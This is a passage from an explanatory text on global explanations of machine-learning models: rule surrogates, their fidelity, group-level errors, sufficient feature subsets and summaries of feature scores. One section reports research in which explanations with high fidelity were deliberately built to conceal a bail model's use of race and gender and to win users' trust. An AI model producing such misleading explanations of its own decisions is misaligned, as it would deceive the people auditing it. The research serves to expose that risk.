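Lakkaraju and colleagues tested MUSE on records of 86,000 bail defendants, 21,000 high-school students and 33,000 people, some of whom doctors had diagnosed with depression. They report detailed results for a five-layer neural network trained on the depression data. MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of ten conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20 to match it. When compared by number of rules, MUSE did no better than Interpretable Decision Sets (IDS), an earlier method that produces unordered rules without the outer level.

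The rules covered 95% to 98% of cases, and only 1% to 2% of cases fell under more than one rule. These figures are to be expected, because the procedure for setting the weights stops when coverage falls below 95% or overlap rises above 5%.

Thirty-three people then each answered five questions about one of three kinds of explanation. A typical question was whether the rules made it certain that a 65-year-old woman was healthy and, if not, what else had to be true. Another eleven people answered the same questions with a MUSE rule set built around the features in each question.

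| Explanation | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 |
| IDS | 89.2% | 231 |
| Ordered rule list | 83.7% | 369 |
| MUSE, built around the question | 98.3% | 78 |

If the three groups were equal in size, each gave 55 answers, and MUSE's lead over IDS is about three answers. The differences in speed are more convincing. However, the researchers marked the answers against the rule set, not the neural network. If a rule set has 80% fidelity, someone who reads it perfectly will still be wrong about the network's prediction for one person in five.

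### Where the errors fall

If a rule set has 90% fidelity over 10,000 loan applicants, it disagrees with the model on 1,000 of them, but readers can't tell from the 90% figure which ones. If 2,000 of the applicants belong to a minority and all the disagreements fall among them, fidelity is 100% for the majority and 50% for the minority.

The errors can also hide discrimination. Suppose the model approves 60% of majority applicants but only 10% of minority applicants, or 200 of 2,000. If the rule set wrongly lists 1,000 of the rejected minority applicants as approved, it shows 1,200 minority approvals, or 60%. An auditor who read only the rules would find equal approval rates.

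Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. An error counts as +1 when the surrogate describes a denial as an approval, and as −1 when it describes an approval as a denial. The difference between two groups' average errors then equals the amount by which the surrogate misstates the gap in their approval rates. In the example, the averages are 0.5 and 0, so the surrogate misses a gap of 50 percentage points.

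They also measured how uneven fidelity is, using small decision trees and additive models as surrogates on four datasets. In data on law students' bar exams, one racial group's fidelity was 13.5 points below the average. On the other three datasets, the worst shortfall for any group was 1.5 points. The group with the poorest fidelity wasn't always a minority, and training the trees on equal numbers from each group didn't reliably help. Detecting a large shortfall therefore requires calculating fidelity separately for each group.

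Reporting fidelity separately for each rule, as *ReasonX* describes for the branches of a surrogate tree, also helps readers see which rules are unreliable. But this might not expose the problem in the loan example, because the wrongly described people could be distributed across many rules, with only a few under each.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions. One reason is that an explanation with imperfect fidelity must be wrong for some cases, a point that Balagopalan and colleagues take up.

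### The same predictions from different features

A surrogate can match all of a model's decisions on a set of cases and still reach them differently. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) wrote that a surrogate tree that approximates a model well "mirrors the computation" the model performs, but the ten applicants are a counterexample. The surrogate built on the history rule was wrong only about applicant 9. If we add a second rule that denies anyone with a missed payment and a history of 10 years or more, the surrogate matches all ten decisions. Yet it still relies on history, which the lender's model ignores, and leaves out card use.

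Two years later, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved the same point formally in *How do I fool you?* and showed how to exploit it. They consider a model that uses only one feature, in data where a second feature always has the same value as the first. A surrogate that uses only the second feature has perfect fidelity. If the first feature is race and the second is a harmless-looking stand-in, the surrogate conceals the model's use of race.

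Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this with 47 law students and data on 32,000 bail defendants. The students agreed that a bail model shouldn't use race or gender, and most often named earlier jail terms and missed court dates as features it should use. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a classifier that did the opposite. They then altered MUSE to leave out or include chosen features, and used it to produce three explanations of this classifier. Forty-one of the students each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations, and decided whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

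| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only jail terms and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row reflects the views of only about ten people, but the differences are very large, and they appeared even though the instructions warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The classifier was a two-level decision set, so it was unusually easy to imitate. A misleading explanation with 98% fidelity might be harder to build for a neural network.

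MUSE offers some protection by letting users choose the outer features. Of six other students who could ask for rules organised by race or gender, only one trusted the model.

Rules can use different features from the model they imitate even when nobody intends to deceive. Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, trained three kinds of model on 30 datasets and imitated each with rules. The rules agreed well with the models on new cases, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.82 or 0.83 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect). They then compared the features in each rule with the same number of the model's most important features. The average overlap (features in both lists divided by features in either) was only 0.18 to 0.25.

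When they made the program try features in order of their importance to the model, the overlap rose to between 0.68 and 0.76, but agreement fell somewhat. The importance rankings are themselves estimates, so these figures show how well the rules match the rankings, not necessarily how well they match the model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) similarly finds that when researchers use one language model to explain another, similar predictions don't imply similar feature attributions.

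Researchers have to intervene in a model to support a claim about how it computes its predictions. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires this for its surrogate rules. After checking that a rule matches the model's predictions, the researchers disable everything in the model except the parts the rule names, and test whether the rule still matches.

### NeuroRule

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, find rule sets by a process modelled on evolution. The program starts with 100 rule sets and runs for 200 generations. In each generation it combines parts of existing sets, randomly changes thresholds, conditions and whole rules, and favours the sets that agree most often with a neural network. Each rule that applies to a case casts a weighted vote for a class, and a default rule handles cases no other rule covers. A second version also favours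 sets with fewer conditions in total.

The tests used three medical datasets, on breast tumours, heart disease and diabetes. The researchers trained small networks with two hidden layers, using only patients whose measurements were fairly typical. They then tested the networks and the rules on other typical patients and on patients with extreme values.

The second goal made the rule sets far shorter. Kodavanti and colleagues measure length by counting conditions instead of rules. With agreement as the only goal, the rule sets averaged between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the dataset and the share of patients used for training. With both goals, they averaged between 1.5 and 13.9. Accuracy on typical patients changed by no more than 2.3 percentage points.

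Although the search maximises agreement with the network, the published results give accuracy against the patients' true classes. We can still work out limits for the fidelity. If there are two classes, the network's accuracy is $a$ and the rule set's accuracy is $b$, then

$$|a+b-1| \le \text{fidelity} \le 1-|a-b|$$

In one breast-tumour test, the network classified every typical patient correctly, so the rule set's accuracy of 94.7% was also its fidelity. That is impressive for an average of 1.5 conditions. In one diabetes test, the network was 72.6% accurate and the rules 71.3%, but their fidelity could have been anywhere from 44% to 98.7%, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped.

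For the breast-tumour patients with extreme values, the rules were 92.5% accurate and the network 75.9%. Kodavanti and colleagues treat such results as a success, since the rules seem to have captured general principles that the network missed. The rule set does look better as a replacement for the network, but worse as an explanation of it, because the two must disagree on at least 16.6% of these patients. A doctor who relied on the rules to understand the network would not learn that it performs poorly on unusual patients.

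### Rules for language models that judge text

Companies increasingly use language models to grade the output of other models or to filter harmful requests. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from two such filters, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard. The rules use concepts such as "violent language" because rules about individual words would be hard to interpret.

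The method first explains single decisions, such as why Granite Guardian or Llama Guard might wrongly block a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking.

1. A separate language model proposes concepts that support each possible verdict, such as "distressing imagery" for harmful and "culinary context" for harmless.
2. LIME finds the words that most influenced the filter.
3. Another prompt to a language model checks each concept against those words and removes the unsupported ones.

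The result is an explanation of the form "harmful because of distressing imagery, despite the culinary context". A second program then groups similar concepts from many such explanations, gives each group a common label, and checks that the label follows from the concepts it replaces. The final rules have a similar "if, despite" form but apply to the whole filter.

Across seven collections of test prompts, the rules agreed with Granite Guardian on 71% to 98% of prompts and with Llama Guard on 57% to 97%. They agreed with Granite Guardian at least as often as an earlier method, a decision tree built from single words, on every collection. The decision tree agreed with Llama Guard more often than the rules did on five of the seven.

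High agreement, like high precision, is easy to get when one verdict is much more common. On one collection, both methods agreed with Llama Guard 73% of the time, but the new rules had an F1 score of 0.70 and the older method had 0.16. F1 falls towards zero when rules miss most members of the class of interest.

The rules are also harder to check than a loan rule. Anyone can verify that an applicant's card use is over 70%, but a person or another language model has to judge whether a text contains "distressing imagery". When a rule's prediction differs from the filter's decision, the rule may be wrong or the text may have been misjudged.

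Eighteen IBM employees tried to predict the filter's verdict on ten prompts each after seeing one of the two kinds of explanation. They were right 60% of the time with the new rules and 58% with the older ones; guessing would give 50%. The difference was not statistically significant, and Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that people struggled to understand the rules. This test was harder than the one for MUSE because participants had to predict the model's own verdicts.

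### What the rules have to match

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity relative to a chosen distribution of cases, which can differ from the one used to build the surrogate. Researchers who report a fidelity figure therefore need to state what they compared the rules with and on which cases.

| Work | Rules compared with | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | A neural network's predictions | Records of people with and without depression |
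| Lakkaraju and Bastani | A rule-based classifier's predictions | Bail defendants set aside for testing |
| Kozielski and colleagues | Predictions of three kinds of model | A fifth of each of 30 datasets |
| Kodavanti and colleagues | A network's predictions in the search, true classes in the results | Typical patients and patients with extreme values |
| Gajcin and colleagues | A filter's verdicts, with accuracy reported separately | Seven collections of test prompts |

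*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) follows the usual practice of comparing rules with the model, in this case for classifiers that work on graphs. Gajcin and colleagues' results show why measuring the rules' accuracy is a poor substitute for this comparison. On one collection of prompts, the older method's rules were as accurate as Granite Guardian but agreed with it only 52% of the time.

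The choice of cases matters just as much. When Gajcin and colleagues pasted unrelated text around the prompts in another collection, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of their rules rose by 4. The rules and the filter had been about equally accurate before the change, so afterwards they must have disagreed on roughly a third of the prompts. Gajcin and colleagues present the result as evidence that the rules are robust, but it also means the rules stopped describing the filter when it became unreliable.

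A stricter test compares the rules with the model only on the cases the model got wrong. If a model is 90% accurate, any rule set that is good at the same task will agree with it most of the time, even if the rules capture nothing particular to that model. *J-Miner* (2026), which extracts rules from language models trained as classifiers, reports this test on 281 misclassified cases. Its rules gave the same wrong answer as the classifier in 66.2% of them, compared with 50.9% for rules based on the surface of the text. Rules with the same variables but with weights fitted to the correct answers still matched 63.7% of the mistakes. Most of the agreement on errors therefore came from the choice of variables, and fitting the weights to the classifiers' own predictions added only 2.5 points.

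## Feature subsets that sort all cases into uniform groups

A rule set can match a model's decisions while relying on features the model doesn't use. Before looking for rules, some researchers therefore look for a few features that are enough to predict the model's decision, either for one case or across a whole population.

### Sufficient reasons for one case

A sufficient reason is a set of features of one case that guarantees the model's prediction, whatever values the other features take. Many papers call it an abductive explanation. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, also require that the set contain no unnecessary features. In their example, a college admits people who passed its entrance exam and also have high grades, work experience or an earlier application. Greg passed the exam, has worked and has applied before, but his grades are low. There are two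 sufficient reasons for admitting him: he passed the exam and has work experience, and he passed the exam and has applied before.

For applicant 1 in the ten-applicant example, the sufficient reason is one missed payment together with card use over 70%. Applicant 3 has two missed payments, which score 4 points, so the number of missed payments is enough by itself. A sufficient reason is thus a rule that fixes each chosen feature at the case's own value and holds for all possible cases.

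One case can have a huge number of sufficient reasons. If a model approves anyone who passes at least 10 of 20 tests, a person who passes all 20 has 184,756 sufficient reasons, one for each set of 10 tests. A reason can also be very long, because it has to hold for every combination of the other features' values, and a single unusual combination can require adding another feature. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), a survey, warns that in some domains sufficient reasons are much larger than people can understand.

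The usual remedy is to let the prediction change occasionally. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the case, $K$ a set of features and $z$ a random case. The local relevance of $K$ is the probability that a random case that agrees with $x$ on $K$ gets the same label as $x$:

$$P_z\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid z_K=x_K\big)$$

A sufficient reason has a local relevance of 1, while the relaxed version only has to reach a threshold such as 0.95, much like an anchor. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured how much this shortens the reasons for decision trees in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, treating all combinations of feature values as equally likely. The table gives the average number of features.

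| Data | Always holds | At least 95% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Income | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Printed letters | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |

The relaxation halves the reasons for the spam filter but hardly changes those for the letters.

Neural networks are harder to explain in this way than decision trees. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) guarantees the prediction only for limited changes to the other features, such as small changes in the brightness of pixels. It also replaces the exact check, which is too slow for realistic networks, with a faster, more conservative one, so a reason may include features it doesn't need.

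### One subset for everyone

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, look for a single small set of features that works for a whole population. They limit its size because psychological research suggests that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables at once. Their measure, global relevance, is the average of local relevance when $x$ is also a random case:

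$$P_{x,z}\big(f(x)=f(z)\mid z_K=x_K\big)$$

The features in $K$ sort all cases into groups, one for each combination of feature values. Global relevance is the probability that the model gives the same label to a random case and another random member of its group. If the model approves a share $p$ of a group, two random members agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$.

Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One model answers yes when both are 1, and another answers yes when exactly one is 1.

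| Features in $K$ | "$x_1$ and $x_2$" | "Exactly one of $x_1$, $x_2$" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |

With no features, all cases are in one group. The "and" model's output is yes for a quarter of them, so the relevance is $0.25^2+0.75^2=0.625$. Splitting the cases by $x_1$ raises the relevance to 0.75, the average of 1 for the half with $x_1=0$, where every output is no, and 0.5 for the other half, which is evenly split. For the "exactly one" model, splitting by either feature alone leaves both groups evenly split, so the relevance stays at 0.5. A program that adds one feature at a time would find no gain from either and may stop, although the two together determine every output.

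A feature subset doesn't include a prediction for each group, so it is not yet a rule. We could turn it into a surrogate by predicting the majority label in each group. The surrogate's fidelity would be at least as high as the subset's relevance. For example, in a group with 80% approvals, two random members agree 68% of the time, but predicting "approved" is right 80% of the time.

A subset can have a high average relevance but work badly for some individuals. Among the ten applicants, missed payments alone have a global relevance of 0.85. Of the four applicants with exactly one missed payment, the model approved only applicant 5, so the local relevance for that applicant is 0.25.

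### Why the average can be easier

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that explaining a whole model is harder than explaining one decision for some kinds of model but not for others. They studied how hard it is to find the smallest set of features that fixes the prediction with no exceptions.

| Model | For one case | For all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
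| Decision tree | Hard (NP-complete) | Fast |
| Neural network | Harder still ($\Sigma_2^P$-complete) | Hard (coNP-complete) |

To explain one case in a linear model, a program can calculate how much each feature contributes and pick the largest contributions. But for all cases, it has to work out whether a feature could ever change the decision, which may depend on an unusual combination of the others. In trees and networks, by contrast, one case can have exponentially many minimal reasons, while the whole model has exactly one minimal set, made up of every feature that can ever change a prediction. A program can therefore test the features one at a time, though each test is hard when the model is a neural network. For the lender's model, the set is missed payments and card use.

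This strict set is often useless as a summary, since a model with 23 features may use all of them. Bassan, Huang and Katz therefore studied the relaxed measures in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026). They found that adding a feature to the set never lowers global relevance but can lower local relevance.

Suppose two features are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and a model denies a case when both features are 1 or neither is, so it denies the case (1, 1). With no features fixed, the model denies five of the nine combinations, so the local relevance of the empty set is 56%. Fixing one feature at 1 leaves three combinations, of which the model denies only one, and the relevance falls to 33%. Fixing both raises it to 100%. A program that starts with both features and removes one at a time, keeping the relevance above 50%, can't remove either. It returns both features, although the empty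 set also meets the threshold.

The global relevance in the same example rises from 0.51 to 0.56 to 1. Adding a feature splits groups into smaller ones, whose approval rates either stay the same or move apart, so agreement never falls. If a group with 50% approvals splits into equal halves with 80% and 20%, agreement rises from 0.5 to 0.68. Once removing any single feature would push agreement below the threshold, removing any combination of features would too. Removing features one at a time therefore reliably gives a set with no unnecessary features.

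This makes a set with no superfluous features easier to find for the population than for a single case. For decision trees with independent features, Bassan and colleagues show that a program can quickly find such a set for the population, but finding one for a single case is NP-hard. The same holds for neural networks and tree ensembles if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. A set with no superfluous features need not be the smallest, and finding the smallest is harder. If the features are also independent, a greedy program that adds features one by one can find a set for the population whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest. For a single case, no fast program can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP.

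Koriche and Bounia object that when there are many features, a file of cases covers only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of their values. For example, grouping the ten applicants by their exact years of history puts each one in a group alone, except for applicants 2 and 4, both of whom the model denied. Every group is uniform, so years of history has a perfect global relevance of 1, even though the lender's model ignores it.

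### The spectral search

Koriche and Bounia avoid this problem by calculating relevance over all possible cases, with each feature drawn independently. They find a good subset with Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into simple patterns. Code each feature and each answer as +1 for yes and −1 for no. The "and" model is then

$$f = -\tfrac12+\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_1x_2$$

and the "exactly one" model is just $-x_1x_2$. Each term is a pattern that involves certain features, and the squares of the coefficients always add up to 1. Koriche and Bounia prove that

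$$\text{global relevance of } K=\tfrac12\Big(1+\sum_{S\subseteq K}\hat f(S)^2\Big)$$

where $\hat f(S)$ is the coefficient of the pattern that involves exactly the features in $S$. For the "and" model with $K=\{x_1\}$, the relevant coefficients are those of the constant and of $x_1$. Their squares add up to 0.5, which gives 0.75, as in the table. In the "exactly one" model, all the weight is on the pair, so a program that looks at patterns can find the pair even though neither feature helps by itself. Features with more than two values or uneven probabilities need more complicated patterns, but the formula still works.

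The search has three steps.

1. **Find the large coefficients.** There are over a million patterns for 20 yes-or-no features, so the program tests them in groups. It divides the patterns into those that involve the first feature and those that don't, and estimates the sum of squares in each group by running the model on pairs of artificial cases. It drops any group with a small sum and divides the rest by the second feature, then the third, and so on. Because all the squares add up to 1, only a few groups can have a large sum at any stage.
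2. **Drop weak features.** The program discards features that carry little weight in the patterns it has found.
3. **Compare subsets.** It tries every subset of the remaining features up to the size limit, adds up the squares for each, and returns the subset with the largest sum. This step needs no further runs of the model.

The user chooses a size limit $k$, a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the program finds a subset whose relevance is within $\epsilon$ of the best that any subset of up to $k$ features can achieve. It treats the model as a black box. Its running time grows only moderately with the number of features but much faster with the other settings. For yes-or-no features, raising $k$ by one multiplies the number of samples per estimate by 4, and halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by 16.

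### Tests against a greedy search

Koriche and Bounia compared their spectral program with a greedy one that adds the most helpful feature at each step. One test used artificial models whose answer depends on whether the number of hidden features equal to 1 is even or odd, which extends the "exactly one" example to larger sets. The spectral program found the hidden features in all 130 runs, including runs with 128 features. The greedy program succeeded in 7 of the 120 runs with at least two hidden features. In another test, a decoy feature helped by itself, but the remaining uncertainty depended on a hidden set of features. The greedy program usually selected the decoy and stopped, while the spectral program was right every time.

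These two tests are designed to make a program that adds features fail. A program that starts with all the features and removes them, like the one Bassan and colleagues describe, should solve both, because removing an irrelevant feature leaves the relevance at 1, while removing the first needed one lowers it to 0.75 or less. Koriche and Bounia didn't include such a program in their comparison.

On real data, the two programs were much closer. Koriche and Bounia trained neural networks on nine datasets with 8 to 20 features, all reduced to yes-or-no tests, and searched for subsets of one to five features.

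| | Spectral | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the best subset | 246 of 270 | 211 of 270 |
| Largest shortfall in relevance | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Settings with the same answer in all six runs | 45 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Time for five features | 4 to 41 minutes | Under a second |

A shortfall of 0.018 would hardly matter to most users. Stability might matter more, since an auditor who runs the greedy program twice could get two different lists of features.

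The guarantee is of little use in judging these runs. With two classes, any subset, even the empty one, has a relevance of at least 0.5. The tolerance was 0.35, so every subset meets the guarantee if the best possible relevance is 0.85 or lower. This was true of four of the nine datasets when five features were allowed. The program also used a hundredth of the samples that the proof requires. The observed results were far better than the guarantee, so the theory is probably too conservative.

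It was also easier to find the best subset by exhaustive search. Koriche and Bounia did this by running each network on every combination of its features, about a million for 20 features, whereas the spectral program needed up to 40 billion model calls. The program should have an advantage when there are too many combinations to try, and it did find three hidden features among 128 in under four minutes. But with about 60 features and a model that spreads its weight over many of them, a run takes several hours and the second step eliminates every feature. The method seems best suited to models that have many features but depend heavily on only a few.

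### The cost of independence

The best three-feature subsets are easy to read. For a network trained on German credit records, the three features are whether the applicant has no checking account, whether the loan lasts over 18 months, and whether savings are below 100. These sort applicants into eight groups with a global relevance of 75.3%, so two applicants from the same group get different predictions about a quarter of the time. Using five features raises global relevance only to 78.3%.

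For COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the three tests are whether a person is over 31, whether they are under 25, and whether they have more than two prior offences. The relevance is 86.2%, but the calculation treats the two age tests as independent. So nearly half of the artificial defendants under 25 are also over 31, and two of the eight groups describe people who cannot exist. Koriche and Bounia consider the independence assumption reasonable for many tables of data but acknowledge that it misses the dependencies in real data. They leave more realistic distributions to future work.

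If we draw the ten applicants' features independently, the relevance of years of history to the lender's decisions falls from 1 to 0.51, the same as for no features at all, while missed payments score 0.81. As with the check on all possible cases, the unrealistic applicants this produces help to show which features the model uses, but they are a poor guide to how uniform the groups are among real people.

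### Merging the reasons for single cases

Another way to describe a whole model is to find a sufficient reason for every case and merge the results. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, a study from August 2026, does this for models that classify the nodes of a graph. In the citation network Cora, for example, the nodes are 2,708 documents, the links are citations, and the features are the words in each document. The model assigns each document to one of seven classes using a weighted sum over the words in that document and in documents up to two links away.

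Because the score is a sum, checking a possible reason is easy. The program keeps the words in the reason, deletes every other word that supports the predicted class, and leaves in every word that counts against it. If the prediction stays the same in this worst case, the reason is sufficient. To find such a reason, the program starts with all the words and removes one at a time as long as the check succeeds. The prediction is then guaranteed to hold if other words are deleted, but not if new words are added.

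The resulting reasons are long. On Cora, half of them contain 32 or more word occurrences, and the longest has 2,426. On PubMed, a larger citation network, they average 629 occurrences. To merge the reasons, the program ignores which neighbouring document a word came from and records only the word and its distance in links. It then trains a decision tree on these records to predict the model's class, and each path through the tree becomes a rule.

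The study compared these rules with those from LogicXGNN, an earlier method, on the same models. Coverage here is the share of nodes that fall under a method's ten broadest rules. Each cell gives the new method's value first and LogicXGNN's second.

| Data | Fidelity | Number of rules | Coverage of ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (artificial) | 100% / 100% | 6 / 4 | 100% / 100% |
| Cora | 90.7% / 78.6% | 77 / 318 | 79.8% / 34.6% |
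| Citeseer | 83.5% / 76.6% | 72 / 445 | 85.5% / 20.4% |
| PubMed | 99.9% / 69.7% | 31 / 153 | 98.8% / 53.4% |

The new rules are fewer and match the model more often on all three citation networks, but they no longer carry a guarantee, as the study acknowledges. A typical reason on Cora fixes dozens of word occurrences, while a merged rule has about eight conditions. A document can meet those eight and still lack the other words that made the prediction certain. Merging also discards how strongly each neighbour influences the document, which the original check used. Finally, the tree is trained to agree with the model as often as possible within a fixed depth, and on Cora it gets about one test document in eleven wrong.

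The fidelity figures also need careful interpretation, because the conditions refer to words in a document's sufficient reason, not simply to words in its text. Applying such a rule to a new document requires first running the model, which already gives the prediction, and then computing the reason for that prediction. The reason contains only words that favour the predicted class over at least one rival, so the tree's inputs contain strong hints about the answer. LogicXGNN doesn't appear to have this advantage.

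## Turning feature scores into patterns over many cases

Feature scores explain one prediction at a time, but people who see a few of them soon generalise. Suppose a film-review classifier gives "memorable" a high positive score in one review and "for" a score near zero. A reader is likely to conclude that strongly positive words always push the prediction up and that the classifier ignores filler words. Such guesses can be wrong, as the "not bad" example showed, but writing them as rules about scores lets us test them on thousands of words. The result is a pattern with a stated scope, much like a rule about decisions.

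### ExSum: testing beliefs about scores

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, introduced a method for writing and testing such rules. An ExSum rule has two parts: a function $a$ that picks out the words the rule applies to, and a function $b$ that gives the range in which their scores should fall. Let $u$ be a word in a particular text, drawn by choosing a text at random and then one of its words, and let $e(u)$ be its score. Three measures describe the rule:

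$$\text{coverage}=P\big(a(u)=1\big),\qquad \text{validity}=P\big(e(u)\in b(u)\mid a(u)=1\big),$$

$$\text{sharpness}=1-P\big(e(u')\in b(u)\mid a(u)=1\big)$$

where $u'$ is another word drawn at random from all the texts. (The full definition of sharpness also leaves out scores exactly equal to the word's own.) Coverage here counts words instead of cases, and validity corresponds to precision. Sharpness guards against ranges so wide that almost any score would fit. If 70% of all words have scores in the range, the sharpness is 30%, and a rule about randomly chosen words would already be valid 70% of the time.

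In the film review, SHAP gave "memorable" a score of 0.479, on a scale where the largest score in the dataset is 1. The dataset also rates how positive each word is, and "memorable" gets 0.638. The reader's belief then becomes the rule that words rated above 0.638 have scores between 0.479 and 1. This rule covers 1.6% of words and has a sharpness of 99.8%, but its validity is only 3.1%, so about 97% of the words it covers score lower. Strongly positive words still get such high scores about fifteen times as often as words in general. Reaching a validity of 90% requires widening the range to between −0.01 and 1, which includes 71% of all words. The wider range supports only the weaker belief that strongly positive words seldom lower the prediction by much. The belief about filler words is also unreliable, since only 64% of them score between −0.05 and 0.05.

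Zhou and colleagues then examined how reliable such beliefs are when they come from 1, 10 or 30 sentences. They used formulas to imitate two kinds of reader. One starts with an expectation, such as that filler words score near zero, and adjusts it to the examples. The other has no expectations and uses the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the example scores. The table gives the average validity of the resulting rules for randomly chosen sentences.

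| Sentences seen | Positive words, with expectation | Positive words, range only | Filler words, with expectation | Filler words, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 45% | 58% | 73% |
| 10 | 71% | 75% | 56% | 84% |
| 30 | 66% | 82% | 57% | 86% |

More examples hardly helped the reader with expectations, which Zhou and colleagues take as a warning against strong prior beliefs. But the other reader's ranges were so wide after 30 sentences, with a sharpness of about 25%, that random words would have fallen within them about 75% of the time. Relative to that baseline, the rules based on expectations did at least as well as the other reader's. The results for a single sentence are bad however they are interpreted, and for positive words they varied greatly with the sentence chosen.

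A person with more data and patience can do better. Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours writing nine rules from 300 sentences, then tested them on 1,910 others. The rules cover every word, with a validity of 89.4% and a sharpness of 26.2%. One of the more informative rules is that "not", "no", "nothing" and similar words almost always lower the prediction, whatever word they modify. This rule has a validity of 89.5% and a sharpness of 65.1%. The "not bad" example alone would have suggested the opposite. Strongly negative adjectives also have more consistent scores than positive words. Zhou suggests that reviewers may be softening their criticism out of politeness (Zewe, 2022, *Unpacking black-box models*).

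The other experiment used LIME scores for a model that predicts whether two questions mean the same thing. Zhou and colleagues expected a word that appears in both questions to have similar scores in each. A margin of 0.07 was enough for 90% validity when the model predicted "different", but the margin had to be 0.18 when it predicted "same". Words without a match mostly pushed the model towards "different" when it predicted that label, but no reasonably narrow range described their scores when it predicted "same". The eleven rules for this model had a validity of 90.0% and a sharpness of 29.1% on about 40,000 question pairs.

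The pattern for matching words concerns how the scores of two words relate, so a rule about decisions couldn't express it. But none of these rules about scores gives the model's decision on any text. Scores for single words also miss combinations of words, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, while an anchor can specify them.

### What an average hides

Most people who want an overview of a model average its feature scores rather than write rules about them. Suppose a hospital's model predicts patients' risk, and a certain drug raises the risk score by 1 for the older half of the patients and lowers it by 1 for the younger half. The drug's average effect is 0, the same as for a feature the model ignores. If we drop the signs before averaging, we get 1, the same as for a feature that adds 1 to everybody's score. A doctor couldn't tell from either average that the drug moves the score in opposite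 directions for the two halves.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, give a similar example with the model $3x_1x_2+x_3+2x_4$, where $x_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The effect of $x_1$ is zero when averaged over $x_2$, but it is $3x_1$ for the cases with $x_2=1$ and $-3x_1$ for the rest. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) calls this problem aggregation bias.

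The software package for SHAP averages each feature's scores, ignoring their signs, and ranks the features by the result. For the ten loan applicants, the short SHAP formula gives averages of 1.28 for missed payments, 0.48 for card use and 0 for history. If the signs were kept, all three averages would be 0, because the formula measures distance from the average applicant. For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers experienced with such tools. All ten used these rankings in their work, though they knew about some of the drawbacks.

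Okeson and colleagues compared the ranking with three alternatives:

- the range, or the gap between a feature's highest and lowest scores;
- the typical range, which leaves out the top and bottom 5% of scores;
- the share of cases in which the feature is among the three most important.

In a model that predicts who earns over $50,000 a year, capital gains ranked third by average score size, at 0.73, compared with 0.43 for weekly working hours. But capital gains were among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. A minority of people with very large scores had pulled up the average for capital gains. Capital losses ranked eighth by average score size but second by range, because of a few extreme values.

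Seven of the developers then described a model, first with the usual ranking and then with all four. Several investigated features whose rank changed. One developer noticed patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is probably a data error. Most also became less sure that they understood the model. One said that the rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals" about each feature. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this, and it seems like a good effect, but they didn't test whether the developers' descriptions became more accurate. The developers also worried about the time it would take to compare four rankings.

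None of the four would reveal the drug's opposite effects. The range would be 2, which shows that the scores vary but not that their sign depends on age. To see that, somebody has to split the patients into groups.

### Giving each group its own scores

If the doctors knew that age mattered, they could average the scores separately for older and younger patients. Finding useful groups is difficult when nobody knows where to split.

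In *CohEx*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) call such groups cohorts. They illustrate them with a model that predicts a disease from a patient's age and the share of relatives who have it. Age matters more on average, but splitting patients into three groups describes the model more accurately. Both features matter for young patients with many affected relatives, only age matters for young and middle-aged patients with few affected relatives, and neither matters much for the oldest patients.

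Their program forms groups as follows:

1. It picks a few cases at random as centres and assigns every other case to the nearest centre.
2. It calculates each case's feature scores using only the cases in its group for comparison, and averages them within the group.
3. It adds or removes centres so that cases in the same group have more similar scores, then goes back to step 2 until the groups stop improving.

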